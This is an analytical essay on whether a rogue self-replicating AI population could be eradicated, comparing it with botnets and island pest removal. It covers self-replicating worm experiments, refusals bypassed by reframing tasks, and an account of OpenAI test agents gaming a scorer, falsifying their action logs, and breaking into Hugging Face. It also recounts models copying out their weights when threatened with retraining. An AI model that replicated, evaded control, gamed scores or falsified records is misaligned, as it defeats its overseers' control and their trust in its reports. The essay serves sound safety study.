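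The comparison is loose, however. Terrorist groups want political change and need supporters, so a government can make concessions or win the supporters over. Most botnet operators want money. A group also counts as ended once it gives up terrorism, even if all its members are alive and free, whereas eradicating an AI population means removing every copy. The database also has gaps, because it covered only international incidents until 1998. Finally, governments settled with groups whose demands they could meet, so 43% is not the chance that an offer to any particular group would succeed.

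### What each lever acts on

Arrest and settlement are two ways people have stopped human operators. Each acts on something those operators have, which a rogue AI population may or may not have.

| Lever | What it acts on in people | Counterpart in a rogue AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | One person's freedom, knowledge and contacts | Weak: seizing a machine removes only the copies on it |
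| Seizing money | Profit, and the means to pay for servers | Strong, if it pays for its computing |
| Loss of customers' trust | Future income | Only if it sells something |
| Fear of prison | The wish to avoid personal suffering | None known |
| Fatigue | Patience, and the appeal of other work | None, though rebuilding may cost more than it is worth |
| Negotiated or voluntary exit | Goals that the operator can reach another way | Possible, under conditions discussed below |

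Arresting Levashov worked because so much depended on one man. If every copy of an AI holds all of the operator's knowledge, defenders who seize 99 machines out of 100 still face a complete operator. But some copies might matter more than others and be worth seizing first, such as one that controls the bank accounts, or a few large copies on expensive hardware that direct many smaller programs. Defenders could also learn more from a captured copy than from an arrested criminal, because they could run it many times on isolated machines to study how the remaining copies are likely to behave.

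Police also have to reach the operator, which they could do with Levashov and Netkairo in Spain but not with Bogachev in Russia. A population spread over many countries would probably have some copies where the authorities will not help, and a single trip abroad could not bring them all within reach, as it can with a human operator. Netkairo exposed himself by trying to get his botnet back. An AI that tries to recover lost machines might similarly expose copies that defenders had not found, although a copy that waits quietly would not reveal any.

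Seizing money carries over better, because an AI needs computers and has to pay for any it doesn't steal. A shortage of money slows the population's growth, which makes removal easier. By the earlier arithmetic, cutting growth from 50% to 25% a period lowers the removal rate that defenders must exceed from 33% to 20%. But freezing an account doesn't delete any copies, and the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) points out in *AI Replication* that an agent short of resources could make them last longer by accepting less accurate results.

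Criminals lose income when their customers stop trusting them, as the booter operators did when most visitors failed to follow them to their new sites. An AI that sold programming work or stolen data would have the same weakness, but one that ran on stolen machines for some purpose of its own would not, because it would have no customers.

Fatigue is hard to separate from fear, even in people. The booter operator who complained about his risky income may have been tired, frightened or both. Levashov, by contrast, continued for almost 20 years. Software does not get tired, but an AI that can plan might still give up if defenders made rebuilding more expensive with each takedown.

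### Rohlf's case against deterrence

Fear of prison is the deterrent police rely on most, and it seems the least likely to work on an AI. In October 2024, Rohlf suspected that law enforcement would deter AI agents less easily than it deters people. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," he wrote. He called the subject understudied and concluded that, for cybercrime in general, the threat of arrest would never be enough by itself.

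Rohlf considered the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low" in the short to medium term, because an AI would first have to buy computing power or break into machines to get it. He thought that small jobs and rewards for reporting software flaws could pay for running an agent but probably not for training new models. He thought ransomware might pay for both, but he saw no model that could yet manage such a business by itself.

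He was equally doubtful about break-ins. He wrote that no model in 2024 could find software flaws and exploit them reliably enough to replicate. He added that even a more capable model would struggle against remote systems it could not examine closely, and that well-designed isolation would contain an agent.

Rohlf's premise that models cannot find and exploit flaws no longer holds. By the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. Rohlf had said that future models might gain this ability, and that escape from an AI's own test environment was the more immediate concern because the AI can inspect the software that confines it there. The change does not refute his other premises. A machine that an AI breaks into may lack the hardware to run a large model, and defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first.

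Rohlf also proposes a measure that has no human equivalent. Developers could deliberately build a weakness into their models, so that other computers could identify them or limit their abilities by sending them certain text. PlugX had an accidental weakness of this kind. Rohlf concedes that malicious developers could remove the feature or leave it out. An AI able to retrain itself might also remove it.

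### Threats and offers

One reply to Rohlf is that an AI can have something to lose even though its weights have no goals and cannot suffer. An agent that uses those weights to pursue a goal can fail to reach it. Rohlf's own scenario includes agents that foresee hardware failures and copy themselves to guard against them. If an agent plans around the risk of losing its machines, defenders can influence its plans by changing that risk.

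Some threats would deter an AI better than others. Prison deters by punishment, which works only on someone who minds being punished. Deleting one copy of an AI may not punish it if its goal does not depend on which copy pursues it. Defenders can also deter by denial, letting an attacker see that he would fail, as Brown and Cox advised. Denial requires only that the AI can predict failure and prefers to avoid it, but it may send the AI towards machines with weaker defences.

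An AI with goals could also respond to an offer. Suppose it values staying free at *V*, being removed at zero, and the terms on offer at *T*. If it puts the chance of removal at *p* and wants the best average outcome, it will accept when

*T* > (1 − *p*) × *V*.

If a rogue AI expects a 20% chance of removal, the terms must be worth more than 80% of what it would gain by staying free. If it expects a 90% chance, they must be worth more than 10%. Defenders who could probably remove the AI without a deal therefore need to offer the least.

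The finding about narrow goals fits this rule. An AI that only wanted to finish a particular calculation might accept a supervised computer to do it on, but one whose goal required most of the world's computers would probably turn down anything people could safely give it.

Both sides would also have to trust the agreement. Defenders might be tempted to delete the AI once it had surrendered, and an AI that expected this would refuse. Police who make a deal with a botnet operator know where he is, but defenders could not easily check that an AI had handed over every copy. It could accept the terms, keep one copy dormant, and return later.

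An agreement is harder to maintain when there are many copies. If each of 500 copies had an independent 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them kept it would be less than 1%. Copies of one model would probably reason alike, so that chance could be much higher, but they might also all decide to break the agreement. Copies that had learned different things might split, as many terrorist groups did, and one dissenting copy could rebuild the population.

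Generous terms would also reward escape, so an AI still under supervision might leave to get them, much as ransom payments encourage kidnappers. To avoid this, defenders would have to offer less than the AI would have had by staying. But an AI that weighed its choices this way left because it expected to do better outside, so it would accept such an offer only if its prospects had since worsened.

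For example, suppose an AI values staying under supervision at 30 and staying free at 100. If it expects a 60% chance of removal, escape is worth 40 to it, so it leaves. An offer worth 25 will not bring it back. If successful removals then raise its estimate to 80%, staying free is worth only 20, and it will accept the same offer. Nobody has tried this with an escaped AI, but the example suggests that defenders would have to show they could remove copies before an offer would do much good.

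## How AI systems have behaved when they spread or were blocked

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had copied themselves from computer to computer in laboratory tests, and hundreds of AI agents had broken into a real company's network. As far as is publicly known, nobody had yet had to remove a self-sustaining AI population, so these cases give no removal rate to compare with those for rats or botnets. They do show whether AI systems respond to obstacles by repeating one method like an ordinary worm, learning from failure, or planning around their opponents as a botnet's operator does.

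### A worm that devises its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built around a small language model. The model's developer had published its weights, so no company could cut off the worm's access to it. The model could run on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, including Windows and Linux servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the test 15 times, leaving the worm alone for seven days each time. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 of those, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper reports 73.8% for machines taken over, which is a share of only the machines whose flaw the worm had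 identified, 31.3 on average.) The copies made further copies, for five generations on average and seven at most.

The worm identified the target's weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, usually because the attack code it had written contained mistakes. It made up for these failures through repeated attempts. When one copy failed on a machine, another could try a different approach, and the copies shared any passwords they found.

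About 30% of the machines remained uncaptured at the end of the week. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, four attempts would capture a machine 90% of the time, so some machines were probably much harder to capture than others. The worm slowed down as fewer easy machines were left, much as Conficker levelled off when it ran out of vulnerable computers.

On each machine, the worm used what it had observed to choose its next approach. Several times it also rewrote its own code, without being told to, after an attempt failed or a local security control stopped it. Guan and colleagues therefore enforced containment from outside the machines the worm could control.

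But the researchers had supplied part of this adaptability. The model chose and wrote its attacks, while the software around it made it abandon an approach after a set number of failures, because otherwise it tended to persist with hopeless ones. The model was also bad at installing copies of itself, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. With these tools, it installed copies on 88% of the machines it had captured.

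### Why one patch would not stop it

A single patch keeps an ordinary worm such as WannaCry out of a machine, but the machines in this test had many weaknesses, including outdated software, weak passwords and badly configured services. Fixing one of these would have protected only the machines that the worm had no other way to enter.

The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model was trained. The researchers set up machines with three flaws from April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public documents about those flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm would have needed its author to write and release a new version to exploit them.

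Patching still helps, because a machine without any of the published flaws and common mistakes the worm depended on would have been safe from it. However, defenders would have to fix every serious weakness on a machine instead of one, and many owners were slow to install even the single patch against Conficker.

The 61.8% figure is not a forecast for a real company, because Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one weakness, let every machine reach every other, and ran no antivirus or monitoring software. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Conficker spread around the world overnight, so a security team monitoring the network would have had time to act. However, the researchers deliberately left out features for hiding the worm, which a criminal would include.

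Nobody tried to remove the worm either. Guan and colleagues claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop it, because the surviving copies would carry on and could reinfect the cleaned ones. They did not test this, and it cannot be true of every subset. Twenty-eight of the 33 machines had no GPU, so copies on them had to query a model running elsewhere. If defenders shut down every GPU the worm was using, the other copies would survive but could not plan an attack until they reached another GPU.

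In the main runs, the researchers provided a shared bank of GPUs, so the worm never had to depend on ones it had captured. In a separate test, it installed and started its model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. An independent population would have no shared bank, so it would need that step to work repeatedly.

### Copying the model across the internet

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues, who work with the California AI safety group Palisade Research, instructed models to break into a server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

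Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Some models often refused the task, and Air and colleagues exclude those runs from their headline rates.

| Model | Refused | Working copy, refusals left out | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% | 6% |
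| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |

The column without refusals better measures what a model can do, while the last column shows what it did when asked. The refusals offer limited protection because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

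The copies could also copy themselves. Air and colleagues gave one instruction to the smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. Each break-in used a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended it. A single chain can't establish how often this would happen.

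In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes the main objections. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test servers to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

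Air and colleagues concede much of the first objection. Each of their servers had a single easy flaw and no defences, and stored its login details where an intruder could find them. The agents also did not have to find a server to attack. The researchers suspect that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would be the hardest part outside a laboratory. They reply that they were mainly testing the copying, and that models are getting better at breaking in.

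That answer is reasonable for a study of what models can do, but it doesn't tell defenders how fast the population would grow or how fast they would need to remove it. Growth depends on every step, including the search for targets, which this test skipped. An 81% success rate on a server the researchers chose is compatible with almost any growth rate on the real internet.

The objection about noise is weaker at companies that develop AI. In some runs the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of copying them from the previous machine, without anyone suggesting it. A large download like that would look normal at such a company, though odd almost anywhere else.

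Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that organisations took to notice an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. A population that doubled every hour would run out of suitable servers long before ten days had passed, so its size would depend mostly on how many such servers existed.

### When something keeps shutting down the copies

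In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to testing removal. They put each of 21 model variants in charge of an online service and told it to keep the service available. The service ran as a group of identical copies, and an automatic process kept reducing their number. The model could add copies to the same group, where the process would cut them again, or start a new group that the process did not touch.

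Eighteen of the 21 variants launched new copies in at least some runs, but only seven started a separate group that lasted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, in 70% of runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. One of the Qwen models kept raising the number of copies back to nine after it fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched the most unnecessary copies but escaped the cuts in only 20% of runs.

Most of these models only made repairs and never moved, even when they could see that the repairs were not working. In this respect they were closer to a fixed program than to a botnet operator. The successful models moved either immediately or after first trying to repair the group.

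These models date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, so models from 2026 would probably do better. Liu and colleagues told the agents to keep the service running, so the results show ability, not a wish to survive. The opponent in this test, unlike the agents, didn't adapt. It never looked for the new group, whereas police who found that a botnet had moved would go after the new servers.

The scores come in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests about ten runs for each variant, so small differences between models mean little. For example, chance could easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved in 70% of runs normally but in 40% when it reasoned at length first.

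### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's network. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

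According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were doing and why. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

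Because of mistakes in the test, many of the agents had tasks they could not complete, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) describes them as searching Hugging Face for the answers. METR, which read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither account suggests that they were trying to escape or harm the company. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

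The agents were organised more like a criminal group than a worm. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents passed on parts of their work. METR estimates that this agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores, so that the rest could learn from the results. Unlike rats, the agents needed only minutes to pass on what they had learned.

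They also tried to predict what OpenAI would do, as a strategic adversary does. Within hours they worked out the secret codes that would have earned them a pass. They did not use the codes, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Instead they spent days trying to tamper with the test and the records of their own actions. METR found small false entries in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

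As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built the check that the agents were preparing for, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day. They had planned against an opponent they did not understand, which supports the DHS warning against assuming that an attacker knows everything.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the messages, and at least one that found them judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

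### Back within three days

OpenAI had already blocked these activities once. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on a server that supplied software to all the agents, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By late June, agents had taken administrator control of the server. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

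On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, OpenAI took it offline and revoked their access. By the next day OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and it restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents set up a new message system using a different method, and some of them reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

This looks like a botnet operator redesigning his network after a takedown, but training could also explain it. Each agent lasted only as long as its own run, so the agents of 8 July were not the ones that OpenAI had blocked. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the first message system was working. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, and it may have strengthened the habit of looking for other agents. If so, the behaviour came back through selection, much as poison resistance spreads among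 rats, without any agent planning to get around the block.

If training produced the habit of looking for other agents, defenders could retrain the model or stop using it, but if the agents worked out the second method from scratch, closing that one too would have gained only a little time. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agent trained into that habit would still have to work out how to reach the others.

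Agents could also use what earlier ones had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code from the earlier activity in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. The Russian hackers who took over old Andromeda infections similarly benefited from someone else's work. Defenders who shut down every agent but leave such material in place make the next break-in easier.

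### How OpenAI shut the agents down

The attack had faded before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the message traffic had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alarm about the company's own network. The next day, staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in.

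OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created and cut the test machines off from the internet. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down everything that used models from the research model's family and locked away the weights. It then found one more version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the computers and could search them freely, but it still took nine days to find the last version.

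The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and were not a self-sustaining population. The agents did not have to find or pay for GPUs, and METR's count of them rose on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched new batches, not because they copied themselves. OpenAI could remove them by switching off its own machines, but nobody would have that option against copies scattered across other people's servers.

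At Hugging Face, the setup was closer to a botnet. The agents had installed a small program on the company's machines that fetched the agents' orders every few seconds, so the agents acted as the operator and the machines as the infected computers. Switching off the agents removed the operator, but Hugging Face still had to deal with its own machines and replace the credentials the agents had stolen.

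Only METR's part of this account is independent. Three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than a thousand long records, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but METR says the report notes any important removal. METR did not check how OpenAI contained the agents, so the dates and numbers for the containment come from OpenAI alone.

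### Spreading without instructions

Researchers asked for the behaviour they observed in the worm and self-replication tests, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes between whether models can replicate and whether they try to without being asked. According to Air and colleagues, the institute reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

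In August 2026 the institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily an attempt to spread, so this figure doesn't measure how often AI systems replicate spontaneously. But the Hugging Face agents also began with unsanctioned actions, such as leaving notes for each other, and went on to much more serious ones.

AI models can also try to escape under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers had arranged both the threat of retraining and the opportunity to copy the weights, so these rates don't apply to ordinary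 use.

A system that escaped would still have to keep itself running. In March 2026, a group of researchers extended current trends and suggested that AI might be able to run unsupervised cyberattacks lasting weeks or months against well-defended networks between 2028 and 2030. Their calculation, which they called naive, assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months and that its cyberattack abilities double every eight. Air and colleagues cite a more recent doubling time of about four months for the length of tasks in general. If that pace continues and applies to cyberattacks, the date would be earlier.

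The same researchers thought that the first such systems would probably not sustain themselves if their operators lost control. To survive, a system would have to get computers and money and keep to its own goals while several parties tried to tamper with it or shut it down. The Hugging Face agents could already divide work and find new routes when OpenAI closed old ones, but OpenAI supplied all the computing for their models. The March researchers also warned that people might not see it coming when systems became able to sustain themselves.

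## Which part of the record predicts better: the argument premise by premise

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had copied themselves between computers, shared out work and found new routes after a block. That makes them look more like the people who run botnets than like rats. The argument for treating botnets as the better guide has four premises:

1. The outcome of a removal depends on how the target responds to it.
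2. Botnets return because their operators respond strategically.
3. A rogue AI population would respond at least as well as those operators.
4. It would lack the weaknesses that ended some of their careers.

If all four premises are true, the odds of permanently removing a rogue AI population are no better than for a botnet, and probably worse.

### Two success rates that measure different things

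Spatz and colleagues found that 88% of island campaigns succeeded, whereas many gangs came back. This contrast is the simplest evidence that a target's response matters, but the two records are counts of different things.

| | Island campaigns | Ten botnet takedowns | Booters seized in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | One species on one island | One named botnet | One attack-for-hire service |
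| Definition of success | Species absent from the whole island | Botnet did not return | Service did not reopen |
| Choice of cases | All recorded whole-island attempts with adequate data | Well-known cases with both outcomes | Every service seized in one operation |
| Bounds of the area | The shore | None | None |
| Result | 88%, or 78% if reinvaded islands count as failures | 3 of 10, including Pikabot, which largely disappeared | 23 of 48 (48%) |

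The gap depends on how success is defined. If a botnet counts as removed when it returns at a small fraction of its old size, GameOver Zeus, Emotet and Qakbot join the three that did not come back, for six successes in ten. Island managers would not accept that definition, because a few surviving rats can repopulate an island. They require every animal to be gone, and by that standard almost none of the ten takedowns succeeded, because most left the machines infected.

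The choice of unit matters even more. An island campaign covers all the land the rats could live on. A single booter was one of about 200, so closing it was more like clearing the rats from one barn on a large farm. Although 48% of the seized booters never reopened, attacks worldwide returned to their old level within about six weeks, so the success rate for the trade as a whole was zero.

Managers also mostly pick islands they expect to clear, while police go after the botnets that do the most harm. When campaigns against insects, weeds and plant diseases had to cover whole countries, only 32% succeeded. That is close to the success rate of three in ten for botnets, although ten hand-picked cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

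### Reach matters as much as response

Conficker counts against the view that eradication depends only on how the target responds. Its creators stopped changing it in 2009, and defenders still could not get rid of it. Whether defenders could reach the whole area may also matter, so the cases should be sorted by that as well as by whether the target could plan.

| | Defenders could reach the whole area | Defenders could not |
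|---|---|---|
| Target could not plan | Islands, mostly small: 88% of attempts succeeded | Conficker without its authors: nearly a million machines still infected after five years |
| Target could plan | OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's computers: shut down within nine days | Botnets: three of ten stayed away |

The lower left cell contains only one case, and the agents in it were trying to pass a test rather than to survive, so it is weak evidence. Still, the difference between the left and right columns is large in both rows.

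A strategic response still matters because it can change what defenders can reach. Lumma's operators moved to a Russian hosting company that no American court could order to help, whereas rats on an island cannot change the boundary of the area being cleared. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A removal succeeds when defenders reach every copy faster than new copies appear, and a target that plans can put some of its copies out of reach.

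### Ordinary skill was enough to rebuild a botnet

Some botnets came back because people rebuilt them, not because defenders had missed a few machines. Police uninstalled Emotet from nearly every infected computer in April 2021, and its operators had it running again by November. Kelihos returned after each takeover while its operator, Peter Levashov, was free, but never after his arrest. Other botnets returned more because the takedown was incomplete. Microsoft disabled most of TrickBot's servers, but the program remained on the infected machines, which the operators could still use. Customers also moved from one gang to another, so crime continued however the first gang responded.

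The operators who rebuilt their botnets did not need exceptional skill. They registered domain names, rented servers and paid for fresh infections. Kelihos's author never fixed the weakness that researchers used four times, and 25 of the 45 botnets that Nadji and colleagues tested had no backup. This strengthens the botnet comparison, since an AI would need only the persistence and routine competence of someone like Levashov.

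But Levashov could lose every infected machine and start again, because his survival didn't depend on them. An AI runs on the machines that defenders are trying to clear. If they clear all of them and destroy the stored copies of its weights, no AI is left to rebuild the population. Like the rats on an island, a rogue AI population can recover from very heavy losses but not from a complete one.

A rogue AI's survival depends on whether at least one group of copies escapes. Suppose there are 100 separate groups, and defenders have a 95% chance of eliminating each. If those chances are independent, defenders will eliminate all 100 less than 1% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a single discovery might expose every group. If there is a 30% chance of such a discovery, the defenders' chance of eliminating every group rises to about 30%. Splitting into more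 groups would not bring it below that unless the AI also made the groups different from each other.

### The dispute over a full shutdown

Researchers disagree about whether a concerted effort could shut down rogue AIs of roughly human ability. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes examined this for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, they considered agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, and that could grow until they did the work of millions of people. They found no decisive barrier to that growth and thought hidden clusters of computers would make a shutdown impractical.

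Wijk has also described how an AI with money could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, or set up sham companies to order them. He said in 2024 that he could buy or rent suitable GPUs from many sellers who asked for very little identification. If the AIs worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, he thought the authorities might well fail to shut them all down. He pointed to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have found very hard to eliminate.

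Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disagreed. He argued that rogue AIs would have to work at the edges of society while people kept trying to find them, and that the more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. He thought it would be hard to stop them from stealing money but fairly easy to stop them from spending it on computing. AIs that spent millions of dollars would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways to detect. Ryan Greenblatt thought Ngo was probably right that rogue AIs would remain less dangerous than the AIs inside companies, but he thought the difference was too small to feel safe. He added that rogue AIs could have a vast supply of skilled labour, which no criminal group has ever had.

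Much of this disagreement disappears once suppression is separated from eradication. Wijk accepts that the authorities could limit the number of rogue AIs and keep them away from most of the world's GPUs. Ngo's point about detection concerns population size. If large populations are easy to find and small ones are hard to find, defenders can reduce the population until it becomes hard to find, but no further.

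Suppose a population grows by half in each period, and defenders can remove 60% of it when there are 10,000 copies, a third when there are 1,000, and 10% when there are 100. The population shrinks from 10,000 and grows from 100, so it settles at around 1,000. Ngo would be right that defenders can keep it small, and Wijk would be right that they cannot eliminate it. By contrast, the sterile flies used against the screwworm become more effective as the target gets rarer. Defenders would need something similar to remove the last copies of an AI.

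Ngo's claim that activity attracts attention fits the events at OpenAI, where the agents' messages set off a security alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But staff let the test continue, so detection helps defenders only if somebody is ready to act on it.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay on a future crowded with AI agents, gives an economic reason to doubt that rogue copies would last. Any company could start a new AI worker for less than a lone rogue copy would pay to keep itself running, so the copy could not support itself through legal work. Cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would already have taken over the illegal work. This argument is good for a copy that has to pay for its computing, but it applies much less to one that steals it, like the experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built. Competition could still slow the growth of such a population, because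 other intruders would be after the same badly secured machines.

### Scarce chips as a shore

An AI's need for hardware is the best reason to prefer the island comparison. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their largest models, but one with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up 10 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so one working copy would need at least 16 such servers. These machines are expensive, and their owners lose income when somebody else uses them. If governments knew where all of them were, defenders could check every one, and the list of sites would limit the search area as a shoreline does on an island.

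The AI could avoid that search by spreading itself over stolen home computers, but it would run more slowly. The same model would need about 417 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and the calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) would have to pass through all the cards in turn. At 20 milliseconds for each step over the internet, one token would take more than eight seconds, and a thousand tokens would take over two hours. The model could work on many problems at once but could not respond quickly to anything.

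Smaller models weaken the comparison with an island. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card. In the self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, a Qwen model of that size made working copies more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of late 2025, although only on easy targets. If small models keep becoming more capable, defenders will have more and more machines to search, even if no AI does anything to add to them.

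Some replicators would need no chips of their own. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents such as those built with OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. Such an agent could copy its software and instructions to new machines while still using a model hosted by a company. A discussion of *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* raises the possibility of text that spreads by instructing any AI agent that reads it to pass it on. The hijacked agents would otherwise continue their normal work, so unusual hardware use would be less likely to reveal them.

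Companies that run commercial models could cut off both kinds of rogue AI, much as police cut a botnet off from its operator, but an agent that could switch to a freely available model would escape that control. Stored copies are also a problem because a file of weights needs no chips until something starts it. Such a file is more like a seed than a rat. People who remove weeds have to keep checking the ground for years after the last plant is gone, because buried seeds can sprout.

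Controlling hardware could still change what kind of target remains. If a few large copies directed many small ones, seizing the chips that can run the large copies would leave a population more like a computer worm, but only while small models are poor at planning.

### What defenders gain against an AI

It is partly true that a rogue AI population would lack the weaknesses of human operators, because some measures that work on criminals, such as the threat of arrest, may not work on software. But it would also have weaknesses that no criminal has. It depends on hardware, its copies may share the same flaws, and defenders who capture one copy can run it repeatedly until they find those flaws.

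Defenders also learn. Those who fought Conficker in 2009 had to block its domain names and wait for owners to clean their machines. Twelve years later, police used Emotet's servers to uninstall it. OpenAI's agents, however, had a new message system within three days of losing the old one. If an AI population adapts in days and police forces take years, learning will not help the defenders much.

AI might help defenders keep up. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the worm that Guan and colleagues built and suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Defenders could use AI to find and repair flaws before a rogue copy exploits them, and they could run it openly on the best hardware. But Conficker survived for years after a free patch was available because owners did not install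 it. Better tools do not solve that problem unless defenders are also willing to enter other people's computers without permission.

### Hunters, vermin and an internet shutdown

Vermeer examined two kinds of program for use against a rogue AI. Both would be narrow tools with little freedom to act on their own. A hunter program would spread to infected machines and delete the AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would compete with the AI for resources by multiplying on as many computers as possible and using up their processing power on pointless calculations.

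To work, the vermin would have to break into machines and change themselves fast enough to survive the AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would also stop on command, although Vermeer warns that the AI might find the command and use it. Even successful vermin would only suppress the AI, because a copy that is short of processing power can recover once the vermin stop. The vermin would also take computing power from everyone else.

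A hunter AI could in principle eradicate the rogue AI. Vermeer questions whether people could build one that was both strong enough and safe, since it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win. Defenders could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to gather stolen machines. He thinks this advantage might make up for the limits that keep the hunter under control, provided that ability depends mostly on computing power.

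The hunter would also have to enter machines the AI already controlled, and the AI might have closed the way in. Conficker did a simple version of this by blocking other programs from using the Windows flaw it had entered through.

People have released hunters before, with mixed results. Settlers in New Zealand introduced stoats in the 19th century to control rabbits. The stoats killed native birds, and conservation managers now try to eradicate them. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install the patch against it. But Welchia disrupted many networks with the traffic it produced. It did contain code to delete itself after a set date.

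The alternative is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect all of it quickly enough to help, because traffic travels through more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most of the traffic. But like the routing measure described earlier, this would contain the AI without eradicating it.

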